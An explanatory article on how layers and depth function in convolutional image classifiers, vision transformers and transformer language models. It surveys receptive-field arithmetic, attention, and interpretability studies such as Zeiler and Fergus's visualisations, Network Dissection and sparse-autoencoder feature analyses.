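# What depth does in image networks and in language models

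## What a layer is in an image network and in a language model

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a set of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. The number of layers is the network's depth. Networks that name the object in a photograph and networks that continue a sentence both have many layers, and since about 2021 many of them have shared nearly the same internal design, the transformer. But researchers describe what happens from the first layer to the last differently for the two kinds of network.

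In the usual account, successive layers of an image network respond to larger and more complex patterns, from edges to textures to parts of objects to whole objects. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) teach a short version in *Image Classification with CNNs*, a lecture from Stanford's computer vision course. First-layer filters often pick out oriented edges and opposing colours, and deeper layers tend to respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters.

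The account of what layers do in language models is newer and less exact than the one for image networks. A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) proposed that these models work in four stages with fuzzy boundaries. In detokenization, early layers join neighbouring tokens into words and names. In feature engineering, the next layers build features of meaning and context. In prediction ensembling, which begins around the halfway point, many components together promote likely next tokens. In residual sharpening, the last layers suppress features that blur the prediction.

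The sequence for image networks lists what the layers represent, while the sequence for language models is closer to a list of what the layers do, so their stages do not correspond one to one. Comparing them requires knowing what a single layer can and cannot do in each kind of network.

### Convolution, pooling and the receptive field

A colour image enters a network as a grid of pixels, with three numbers at each position for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small block of weights, called a filter, across this grid. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. In an example from Li and colleagues, a 5 × 5 filter on a 32 × 32 image has 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights plus one constant. The filter fits into 28 positions along each side, so it produces a 28 × 28 map of responses. Six filters produce six maps, or channels, and each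 filter in the next layer spans all six. Without a nonlinear function between the layers, commonly one that sets negative values to zero, the whole stack would be equivalent to a single linear operation.

Two restrictions define a convolutional layer: each unit depends only on a small patch of the layer below, and the same weights apply at every position. A filter that detects a vertical edge in one corner therefore detects it everywhere. Ten 5 × 5 filters on the 32 × 32 image have 760 learnable numbers, including constants. With a border of zeros around the image to keep the maps at full size, they produce 10,240 outputs. A layer that connected each of those outputs to every input value would need about 31 million weights.

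Most convolutional networks also shrink their maps as depth increases. One method is pooling, which commonly keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. This halves the width and height and makes the response less sensitive to small shifts. Another method is to move the filter two positions at a time instead of one. The number of positions it moves is called the stride.

The first effect of depth in such a network is to enlarge a unit's receptive field, the region of the input that can affect it. With a single row of pixels and filters three pixels wide, a first-layer unit depends on 3 pixels. A second-layer unit depends on three neighbouring first-layer units, whose patches overlap and together cover 5 pixels, and a third-layer unit depends on 7. Each layer adds the filter width minus one, so L layers of width K give a field of 1 + L(K − 1). With three-pixel filters, a network needs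 112 layers before one unit can depend on the full width of an image 224 pixels across, a common input size.

With stride 2 the growth is much faster. Neighbouring first-layer units now sit two pixels apart, and they cover pixels 1–3, 3–5 and 5–7, so a second-layer unit depends on 7 pixels. Neighbouring second-layer units sit four pixels apart and cover 1–7, 5–11 and 9–15, which gives 15 pixels in the third layer. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the general rule. Each layer adds its filter width minus one, multiplied by the strides of all the layers before it:

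r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁

Here r is the receptive field, kₗ the filter width of layer l and s the strides.

| Stacked 3 × 3 layers | Receptive field, stride 1 throughout | Receptive field, stride 2 throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 pixels | 3 pixels |
| 2 | 5 pixels | 7 pixels |
| 3 | 7 pixels | 15 pixels |
| 7 | 15 pixels | 255 pixels |

Working networks combine the two. Araujo and colleagues computed a final receptive field of 195 pixels for a version of AlexNet, the network whose success in 2012 made this design dominant. The figure is 212 for the later VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50 and 1,507 for the 152-layer ResNet. The last is several times the width of the image. In both ResNets, every unit at the end can therefore depend on every pixel.

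The pixels in a unit's receptive field do not all influence it equally. With two stacked filters of width three, the middle one of the five pixels reaches the unit by three paths, its neighbours by two each and the outermost pixels by one each. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo et al., 2017) showed that influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve, and that the region with significant influence takes up only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field.

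The receptive field still limits the size of the visual patterns that a layer can detect, and *Size Matters* (2021) treats it as the upper bound. A unit with a field of 7 pixels cannot detect a face 100 pixels wide, whatever the training data. Part of the progression from edges to objects therefore follows from the wiring alone. But a unit with a field as large as the image can also respond to a patch of fur, so experiments are needed to show whether late layers represent objects.

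### Tokens, attention and the residual stream

A language model first looks up a learned vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, for each token in its input. Every layer then adds something to the vector at each token position, and this running vector is called the residual stream. A transformer layer (or block) has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately.

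Attention works by matching, which Torralba, Isola and Freeman compare to retrieval from a database in the chapter *Transformers* of their textbook *Foundations of Computer Vision* (2024). The layer multiplies each token's vector t by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, a query (q = W_q t), a key (k = W_k t) and a value (v = W_v t). To update one position, the layer takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every available position. It divides these scores by the square root of the number of entries in the query vector, and the softmax function turns them into positive weights that sum to one. The layer then averages the values using these weights. If three positions have scaled scores of 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the first position's value contributes most to the average. Each layer runs several of these operations, called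 attention heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices, so different heads can match on different properties.

A convolutional filter uses the same weights for every image, while attention computes its weights from each input. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (Yuille and Kersten, 2026) therefore contrasts the fixed, local context of convolutional units with the adaptive, long-range context of transformers. The MLP in a transformer layer applies the same function at every position, without combining information across positions.

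Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, give the arithmetic for the type of transformer that they study, which includes the Llama and Qwen model families. With h for the residual stream as it enters a layer:

a = Attention(Norm(h))

m = MLP(Norm(h + a))

h_next = h + a + m

Norm rescales the numbers to keep them in a manageable range. Each layer only adds to the stream, so the final vector is the starting vector plus everything the layers contributed. Some models vary the order. In Pythia, a family of models that Lad and colleagues tested, attention and the MLP run in parallel on the same h, so the MLP in the first layer depends only on the current token.

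After the last layer, the output step rescales the final vector and multiplies it by a matrix with one column for each token in the model's vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. During training, the model makes this prediction at every position at once. A mask sets the attention weights on all later tokens to zero so that the model can't use the token it is supposed to predict.

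Within that mask, a position can draw on any other, however far away. Torralba and colleagues give the example of a two-layer convolutional network with filters of width three, which cannot compare the first and seventh items in a row because its receptive fields are 5 wide and no unit depends on both items. A third layer would be just enough. In a transformer, the seventh position can draw on the first in layer one, and could do so even if they were thousands of tokens apart. Lad and colleagues found that early attention goes disproportionately to nearby tokens, but the models learned this pattern and the architecture does not impose it.

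A transformer needs later layers even though its first layer already has full reach. A first-layer head can fetch only the raw vector of the token at another position, perhaps with that token's place in the sequence. A computation that needs the result of an earlier one has to happen in a later layer, and Csordás and colleagues point out that depth therefore limits how many steps the model can perform one after another. Adding layers to a transformer adds only steps, while adding them to a convolutional network also extends reach. This is probably the most important difference to remember when reading claims about what "deeper" layers do.

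### The vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied a plain transformer, the design used in language models, to images. Its vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and treats each one as a token. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, a 224 × 224 image becomes 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. The network flattens the 768 colour values of each patch into a list and maps it to a token vector with one learned matrix. This is equivalent to a convolution whose filter width and stride both equal the patch size. The rest of the network follows the transformer design described above, but without the mask, so every patch can draw on every other patch from the first layer on.

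If the patches are shuffled, attention and the MLP produce the same outputs in the same shuffled order. The network therefore needs position codes, added to the input, to identify where each patch lies. To classify the image, the network can sum the final vectors of all patches and apply one linear layer to the total. Torralba and colleagues warn against reading the vector at a given position as a description of the patch that started there. After a few rounds of attention, that vector may hold information from anywhere in the image.

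Vision transformers are a useful test of what depth does because their early layers are not limited to small regions of the image, as those of convolutional networks are. They could in principle represent complex content from the start. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) reports that four vision transformers still progress from simple to complex content. If so, narrow receptive fields cannot be the whole explanation for that progression.

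### Why a direct comparison misleads

A convolutional image classifier and a language model differ in several ways, any of which could make their layers do different things.

| | Convolutional classifier | Vision transformer | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest input element | pixel | patch of pixels | word or piece of a word |
| Reach of a first-layer unit | a few pixels | the whole image | all earlier tokens |
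| Shape of the representation | maps shrink, channels multiply | constant | constant |
| Training target | one label per image | one label per image, or a target that needs no labels | next token at every position |

A single pixel carries almost no information about what a picture shows, so a classifier has to compute "dog" from many pixels. If "dog" is a token, a language model starts with a vector that belongs to that word alone, because people had already invented the symbol and the tokenizer kept it whole. The progression from edges to objects in image networks may have no counterpart in language models simply because that work was done before the first layer. Language models still have to assemble some words from pieces. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) notes that models receive fragments of words while meaning usually attaches to whole ones. *Weight-based Analysis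 of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes the case that gave detokenization its name, from work by Elhage and colleagues in 2022. The tokenizer had split "Libertarian" into "Libert" and "arian", and some neurons in early layers responded to the full word.

The training objective (what the network learns to do) also differs. A classifier gives one answer per image and can discard information irrelevant to that answer. A language model predicts the next token at every position, and the vector at each position is used both for that prediction and, through attention, by later positions. The last layer's output is used only for prediction, because no attention follows. There is therefore more reason to expect a language model to have a stage devoted to preparing the output than one devoted to recognising anything.

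ResNets and transformers also differ in the shape of their layers' outputs. In the ResNet-50 that Dorszewski and colleagues used for comparison, the number of channels grows from 64 in the first layer they examined to 2,048 in the last, while their vision transformers keep 768 numbers per token through all 12 blocks. ResNets do have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, but the running sum changes size whenever the feature maps shrink. Constant width makes transformers much easier to experiment on, because any layer can take any other layer's output as its input. It also allows a kind of redundancy that changing shapes partly rule out.

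Image networks and language models count layers differently. The 50 in ResNet-50 refers to individual layers with weights, whereas each of a transformer's 12 or 48 layers is a block containing attention and an MLP. Researchers therefore often compare layers by relative depth, which is a layer's position as a fraction of the total. Layer 6 of the 12 in the smallest GPT-2 model and layer 24 of the 48 in the largest are both at relative depth 0.5. This measure is convenient, but it assumes that a deeper network spreads the same sequence of processing steps over more layers.

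Vision transformers help to separate these factors because they share their architecture with language models and their data with convolutional networks. The four vision transformers that Dorszewski and colleagues studied share a 12-block architecture but differ in training objective: one learned from labels, one from matching images with captions, one from filling in hidden patches and one from a training signal that the method generates itself. Their training images also differed, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the objective.

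### Three ways to use depth

A network with 48 layers need not perform 48 different operations. In composition, each layer builds new features from those that earlier layers made, so the order of the layers is essential. To complete "the capital of the country where the Louvre stands is", a model working this way would first find the country and then look up its capital in a later layer. Alternatively, Csordás and colleagues write, the extra layers of a deep model may only spread out a computation that a shallower model could also perform.

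That spreading can take two forms. In smooth refinement, successive layers take small steps along one smooth path from input to output, and a network with twice the layers follows the same path in steps about half as long. Lad and colleagues describe a related idea for language models, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer nudges the vector in a direction that lowers the prediction error. In ensemble averaging, similar layers each add a noisy estimate of the same quantity, and their errors partly cancel. If n estimates have independent errors of equal size, the typical error of their average is smaller by a factor of √n, so four layers halve the error of a single layer and sixteen quarter it.

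One network can use composition, refinement and averaging at different depths. If layers compose, removing one should break everything built on it. If they refine or average, removing one should do only mild damage, because the network loses just one small step or one member of the average. So if a network still works well after losing a layer, that is evidence against strict composition at that depth, but it doesn't show whether the layers there refine or average.

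### Tools for looking inside

Researchers who study depth often use the same few methods, each of which measures something narrower than it may seem to. Most of these methods are used to study features, which are properties that the network represents, rather than units, which are single neurons or channels. A feature may be spread across many units.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the activations of one layer to predict a property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If the probe succeeds, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the property, but this does not show that the network uses it. By training one probe per layer, researchers can find where a property becomes easy to recover.

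The logit lens applies the model's own output step to the residual stream after an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a full set of next-token probabilities at each depth and requires no training. Researchers usually compare these probabilities with the final prediction using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is zero when they are identical. A poor match in early layers can mean that the model has not yet formed a prediction, or that the information is present in a form the output step does not decode.

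One unit in a layer often responds to several unrelated things, and researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a dictionary, which usually has many more features than the layer has units. It is trained to reproduce the original activations while keeping most features at zero. Researchers then inspect the inputs that activate each feature most strongly and try to name it. The features found depend on the dictionary's size and on how strongly training enforces sparsity, so they are partly a product of the method.

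Layer deletion tests what a layer contributes by leaving it out. In a transformer, the experimenter sets h_next = h for one layer, runs the others as usual, and measures how much the output changes. Lad and colleagues also swapped neighbouring layers to test whether their order matters. Residual connections make deletion possible. In a plain convolutional network, zeroing a layer's output leaves the next layer with no signal, and even in a ResNet, a layer can't simply be skipped where the feature maps change size. The damage from a deletion may come from losing the layer's computation, from giving later layers vectors unlike any they received in training, or both.

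## What units respond to at each depth in image networks

The first layer of a convolutional network is easy to inspect because its filters multiply red, green and blue values, so each filter can be viewed as a small colour picture. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) reports that networks trained on photographs nearly always learn blobs of colour and Gabor filters, which are small patches of stripes that respond to an edge at one angle. The same filters appear with different datasets and training objectives, and researchers who get anything else tend to suspect a bug.

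Filters in the second layer combine the outputs of first-layer filters, so their weights don't form a picture. The usual account of what later layers detect therefore rests on less direct evidence than its claim that the first layer detects edges.

### Tracing activity back to pixels

Much of the evidence about what units respond to at each depth began with Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They trained an eight-layer network, similar to AlexNet, on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. To find out what had activated a unit, they kept its activation, set all others in the layer to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse. Pooling discards the position of the value it keeps, so they recorded each position during the forward pass and used it in the reverse pass. The result looks like a fragment of the original photograph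 that contains only the structures the unit responded to.

"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" shows the nine strongest responses for a random selection of channels, with reconstructions of the patterns that caused them. Channels in layer 2 responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour. Those in layer 3 responded to textures, such as mesh, and to text. Layer 4 channels responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 channels to whole objects in varied poses, including dogs and keyboards. The nine photographs for one layer 5 channel seemed to have nothing in common, but the reconstructions showed that it responded to grass in the background. A unit in a late layer can therefore respond to something specific other than the labelled object.

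Zeiler and Fergus also checked their reconstructions by sliding a grey square across a photograph. Activity in a layer-5 channel dropped sharply when the square covered the region shown in the reconstruction, which is good evidence that the reconstructions are accurate. The test also showed that a channel can respond to one part of an image while the classifier relies more on another. In a photograph of a car, the most active channel responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier's answer depended more on the wheel.

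The most detailed inventory of early units is for InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), a 2014 image classifier with about 10,000 units. Researchers sorted the 1,056 units in its first five layers into families by hand. The first layer consists mostly of Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors. Many second-layer units respond to the same edges but are less sensitive to their exact position and to which side is dark. In the third layer, about a quarter of the units detect lines, and others detect tiny curves and corners. The fourth layer adds detectors for larger curves, triangles and small circles. The fifth has units that respond to spirals, parted fur, boundaries between objects and very small heads. Later work traced how the network builds some of these features from simpler ones.

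This inventory only loosely supports the usual account. The fifth layer still contains plain colour detectors alongside early head detectors, so the range of features widens with depth but simple ones remain. The families are working categories, and the researchers had low confidence in some of them. Many fifth-layer units fit no short description because they respond to certain animal parts and much else. *Feature Visualization*, which shows synthetic images for the units of the same network, describes the textures in the fourth and fifth layers as increasingly complex but still very local.

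Some units may seem impossible to describe only because researchers look at them one at a time. Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on these five layers and found that at least some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help to represent interpretable features.

### General layers and specific layers

Yosinski and colleagues measured how useful each layer is for a new task. They split ImageNet's classes at random into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. Then they copied the first n layers of the A network, froze them, added untrained layers on top and trained only those on B. The copied features are general if the resulting network performs as well as one trained wholly on B, and may be specific to A if it does worse.

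Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly. Copying three layers reduced accuracy slightly, and copying four to seven reduced it more. In a control experiment, the researchers froze the first n layers of the B network and retrained the upper layers on B itself. Although the task was the same, accuracy fell when they cut the network in the middle, particularly after layers 4 and 5. Neighbouring layers had apparently adapted to each other while they trained together, and new upper layers could not relearn this adaptation. The losses from copying therefore don't by themselves show that features become steadily more specific from layer 3 onwards.

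This lost co-adaptation explains most of the drop at layers 3 to 5, while specialisation explains most of it at layers 6 and 7. The change from general to specific features therefore comes later than it appears from the raw results. The middle layers' fragility also fits composition better than averaging, since the upper layers evidently relied on details of the features below them.

How general a layer's features are depends on the pair of tasks. Features transferred less well when Yosinski and colleagues put man-made things in one half of the dataset and natural things in the other. The experiment also doesn't show what a layer detects, since any mixture of edges, curves and textures could transfer perfectly.

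### Counting detectors with Network Dissection

Sorting units by eye is slow and hard to check. The survey *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) calls the interpretation of visualizations subjective because it usually relies on inspection by the method's inventors. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) scored units instead. They assembled a set of images in which people had marked 1,197 visual concepts, most of them pixel by pixel, and measured how well each unit's strong responses coincided with each concept.

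For every unit k, the method finds the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. It enlarges the unit's activation map to the size of the image and keeps the region above the threshold, M_k. It then compares this region with the marked region L_c for concept c, adding up over the images:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k ∩ L_c| / Σ |M_k ∪ L_c|

IoU (intersection over union) is 1 if the two regions always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. A unit counts as a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score exceeds 0.04.

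That threshold is very low when a concept covers about as many pixels as the unit's strong responses. If each covers 0.5% of the pixels, the unit passes when only about 8% of its strong responses fall on the concept. High scores are harder to reach for large concepts. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels, the score is only 0.005/0.05 = 0.1 even when every strong response falls inside it. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold alters the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

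*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the journal version of this work, gives counts of units for each convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. To produce these counts, raters wrote a phrase for each unit after seeing the patches that activated it most, and other raters judged whether the phrase was right. The table lists the units whose descriptions passed. The receptive fields are calculated with the formula in the previous section.

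| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptive field (pixels) | 11 | 51 | 99 | 131 | 163 |
| Units with a valid description | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
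| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |

Colour units fall from 63% of the described units in layer 1 to 6% in layer 5, while object units rise from 4% to 59%. This is the expected trend, but the network has no stage where it represents parts but not yet whole objects. In layer 3, where part units first appear, object units outnumber them by 109 to 13. This may simply be because people find it more natural to write "dog" than "dog's muzzle". The object descriptions in layer 2, where receptive fields span no more than 51 pixels, are also less reliable. Raters endorsed them 68% of the time, compared with 90% in layer 5.

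The automatic labels were weakest in the early layers. Raters accepted 37% of the labels in layer 1 and 71% in layer 5. The concept list helps explain this, since it has 584 objects but only 47 textures and 11 colours, and no category for edges or curves. The best-known method for counting what layers detect therefore can't count edge detectors, which the usual account starts with. It can also mislabel simple units. For example, one unit in the fifth layer of InceptionV1 correlates best with cats but seems to respond to whiskers that point left.

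Single units seem to be worth examining. Bau and colleagues multiplied the 256 outputs of AlexNet's last convolutional layer by a random rotation, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of the old ones. The rotation lost no information, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Zhou and colleagues then retrained the layers above on both versions and reached nearly the same accuracy, 51.9% without the rotation and 51.7% with it. A network can therefore perform about as well with far fewer interpretable units, and a layer with few detectors may hold as much information about objects as one with many.

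What the units detect also depends on the training task. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more object detectors than networks trained to recognise objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. AlexNets trained without labels, for instance to put shuffled pieces of an image in order, had many texture detectors and few object detectors. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs developed almost no colour detectors, because its input had no colour.

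*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) extended the counts to VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, again trained on scenes. Units in the last of these layers matched 51 object classes and 22 kinds of part. Units two layers earlier matched 28 object classes and 25 kinds of part. Here parts do peak before objects, but the difference is small.

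The same researchers dissected a network that works in the opposite direction, turning a list of random numbers into a picture of a kitchen. The fifth of its 15 layers matched the most objects and parts. The generator's last layers have to produce pixels, just as a classifier's first layers have to read them. So the rise from simple to complex content is a property of networks that go from pixels to labels, not of depth alone.

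### Vision transformers

Vision transformers can test whether this progression needs small receptive fields, because their early layers have none.

Early attempts to visualize the units of vision transformers failed, and in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) attributed this to the choice of units. They started from random noise and adjusted the image step by step until it strongly activated a chosen unit. This produced meaningless patterns for queries, keys and values, but recognizable images for units inside the MLP, which expands each token's 768 numbers to 3,072. This is probably because a wider layer has more units, so each is less likely to combine several properties. From early to late layers, the images progressed from edges and textures to parts and then to objects, as in convolutional networks. A vision transformer trained on images and captions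 also had units for more abstract themes, including one that responded to images connected with death.

The same study found that activations in vision transformers stay local until the last layer. For example, a layer-5 unit for gravel was active on the patches that showed gravel and inactive on those that showed a lizard sitting on it. Many vision transformers classify from an extra token, the class token, which the network updates alongside the patches. When Ghiasi and colleagues instead applied the trained classifier to the final vector of a single patch, it was right for 75.75% of images on average, compared with 84.20% when using the class token. The last layer had apparently spread information about the whole image to every position. The warning against reading a token as a description of its own patch therefore applies mainly to the end of the network, at least for the model in this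 test.

#### 6,600 labelled features

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) covers every depth more systematically. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of three vision transformers: one that learned from image labels, one (CLIP) that learned from captions, and one (DINOv2) that learned from images alone. They then labelled 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in total, by looking at the patches and images that activated each feature most.

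Features for colours and lines dominated the early layers, and features for objects and other meaningful content became prominent in the later ones. The early features depended on the patch grid. One detector for L-shaped corners responded when a corner fell inside a single patch but not when the grid split it. A later feature, in the sixth layer, responded to the foreheads of many different animals.

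Since the authors did the labelling themselves, they also ran a blind test of whether the features were interpretable. They mixed features with raw neurons and asked 16 students from outside the field to mark each as interpretable, perhaps interpretable or not interpretable. Both the authors and the students rated the features as more interpretable than the neurons at every layer. Scores were highest in the early and late layers and lowest in the middle. The middle-layer features that were hard to interpret included some for the narrow space between two objects and for vanishing points in perspective. These features do not clearly fall between texture and object, and the familiar sequence has no category for them.

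The second layer contained curve detectors, a type of unit already known from InceptionV1. Each detector responded to synthetic curves within a particular range of angles, and together they covered all directions. Many early features also responded to position, such as a given row or column of patches, whatever the image showed.

#### From features to a decision

The same study connected features across layers by estimating how much each one contributes, through later features, to the score of the predicted class. A circuit is the set of the most important features at each layer. Its faithfulness is the share of the full model's score that it recovers:

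faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the class score, C the circuit, G the full set of features and ∅ the empty circuit. Faithfulness for the label-trained transformer was 94%, averaged over circuits of different sizes. Circuits of randomly chosen features reached 30%, and circuits of raw neurons selected with the same method reached 61%.

For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit consisted mainly of features for green in layers 0 to 5. A feature for round shapes appeared in layer 6 and one for round fruit in layer 8. In layer 9, a feature that combined colour and shape responded only to Granny Smiths, and it persisted to the end of the network. For freight cars, the circuit included a feature for graffiti, which often covers freight cars in ImageNet. Removing one misleading feature of this kind for each of seven classes made the model better at telling real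 members of a class from images that showed only the misleading cue. Its score on this task rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, and its overall accuracy barely changed.

These experiments show that the labelled features affect the output, which labelling alone cannot establish. However, the circuits average each feature over all patches and omit the attention and MLP computations between layers. They show which features are present at each layer and which matter for the answer, but little about how a layer combines features for roundness and greenness into one for apples.

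#### Naming neurons automatically

Dorszewski and colleagues used CLIP to name single neurons in four vision transformers and, for comparison, ResNet-50. For each neuron, they found the images that activated it most, then chose the word that CLIP associated most distinctively with those images from a list of 20,000 common English words. They kept neurons whose match was better than their layer's average, which left a little over 300 of the 768 neurons per transformer layer.

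Colours were the largest category in the first layer of all four transformers and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were common in early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants dominated late ones. ResNet-50 showed the same order, with more textures in the middle. The researchers used a separate network to rate how complex the most activating images looked. These ratings rose with depth except in DINOv2, where they peaked in the middle layers, dipped and rose again at the end.

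The number of different concepts rose from fewer than 100 in early layers to about twice that in late ones. Because the transformers have the same width throughout, the increase cannot come from late layers having more neurons. Some of it may come from language, since only 45 of the 1,450 words that the method ended up using were colours, while 449 were objects and machines. In the first layer of the label-trained transformer, 19 neurons shared the label "green", and they may well have responded to different shades or arrangements that no common word distinguishes. There is also no common word for a curve detector tuned to one angle. The two studies of transformers agree on the overall trend, but only the one with human labels could have found the curves.

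After three of the transformers were fine-tuned (trained further on a new task) to classify blood cells, they had more neurons for colours and textures and fewer for objects, animals and plants. So late layers contain object detectors when the task requires recognising objects.

Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that recognising an object may take several nonlinear steps in any architecture, which would help explain why vision transformers and convolutional networks share this broad progression. The two architectures differ more in how similar their whole layers are to one another.

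### When features settle during training

In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the patterns that most strongly activated the lower layers stopped changing within a few passes through the training data (epochs), while those for the upper layers took 40 to 50 epochs to develop. This order might be expected if later layers build on earlier ones.

Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, found something closer to the reverse. They trained a small 12-layer vision transformer for 300 epochs, used sparse autoencoders to extract features at many points in training, and tracked the layer at which each feature was easiest to detect. They say a feature migrates if this position shifts by more than one layer. Most migration happened early in training and went towards shallower layers, with the average shift peaking at about 2.5 layers.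 Migration towards deeper layers was rare, involving at most 4% of features at any point. Features in deep layers settled sooner and more firmly than those in shallow ones.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. Zeiler and Fergus judged by eye whether a unit's preferred pattern had stopped changing, whereas Järve and colleagues measured where in the network a feature was located. Järve and colleagues also examined only the class token. Ghiasi and colleagues had shown that a vision transformer still classified 78.61% of images correctly when the class token and the patches could not exchange information until the last layer. The class token therefore seems to collect most of its information late, and its features in early layers may be a poor guide to what the patches represent in those layers.

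Migration towards earlier layers suggests that a network may first compute a feature in a late layer and then learn to make it available in an earlier one. It does not imply that units turn from texture detectors into object detectors. Bau and colleagues looked for that progression in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and did not find it. Object and part detectors emerged there directly, after about 10,000 training steps.

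Later layers can keep simple features that earlier layers computed. Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, estimated how complex the features of a convolutional network are at each depth. According to Dorszewski and colleagues' summary of the result, simple features appear early and complex ones late, and residual connections carry the simple ones forward. The green features in the Granny Smith circuit are a likely example from a transformer. A colour feature found in a late layer of a network with residual connections may therefore have been computed earlier.

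### Objects or local patches

Researchers can label a late unit "dog" even if it only adds up evidence of fur from across the image and doesn't represent a dog's shape. This is the most serious challenge to the last step of the edge-to-object account.

Geirhos and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether whole networks classify images by shape or by texture. They used images that combined the outline of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. People usually named the shape, while standard convolutional networks usually named the texture.

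Brendel and Bethge (2019) built networks, called BagNets, that cannot use overall shape. A BagNet scores small patches of the image separately and adds up the scores, regardless of where the patches lie. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, the correct class was among the five highest-scoring classes for about 88% of ImageNet images. High accuracy on ImageNet is therefore possible without any unit that represents a whole object. Ordinary networks may still work differently, since they can use overall shape.

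Burgert and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the cat-and-elephant test was flawed because presenting two conflicting cues shows which cue the network favours, but not how much it relies on either. They suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and measured how far accuracy fell. By this measure, convolutional networks depended mainly on local shape, and newer training methods and architectures reduced that dependence.

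The reply weakens the claim about texture more than it weakens the challenge to object detectors. A late unit could collect local shapes, such as the curve of an ear or the spokes of a wheel, from across an image without representing how they fit together. Vision transformers may differ. Ghiasi and colleagues found that they depend less on fine detail than convolutional networks do, and still perform well without it. This is compatible with greater use of overall shape, though coarse patches of colour would also remain after fine detail is removed.

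Inspection studies mostly cannot show whether a unit responds to an object or to its surface, because real photographs rarely separate the two. Bau and colleagues found a unit in their scene network that responds to airplanes, although "airplane" was never one of the labels. A single threshold on the unit's activation distinguished airplanes from other objects in a different dataset, ImageNet, with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. But a unit that detects wings or smooth metal could produce the same result. A decisive test would use images of an airplane's parts in the wrong arrangement.

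### What the strongest responses leave out

Nearly all the methods above characterise a unit by the inputs that excite it most, so they reveal little about its weaker responses. Network Dissection, for example, discards 99.5% of a unit's activations before making any comparison. A unit that responds strongly to lamps and moderately to windows will look like a lamp detector, even if the network uses the moderate responses just as much.

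Synthetic images can also misrepresent what a unit responds to. In *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, Geirhos and colleagues (2023) modified networks so that the image generated for a unit showed an arbitrary pattern, without changing how the networks processed ordinary photographs. They also found that unmodified networks process such synthetic images quite differently from natural ones. A clear synthetic image of a dog is therefore weak evidence that a unit detects dogs in photographs. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses real patches for this reason, and adds that synthetic images generated for vision transformers tend to be harder to interpret. This objection affects Zeiler and Fergus's reconstructions less, because they start from real photographs and the grey-square test checks them independently.

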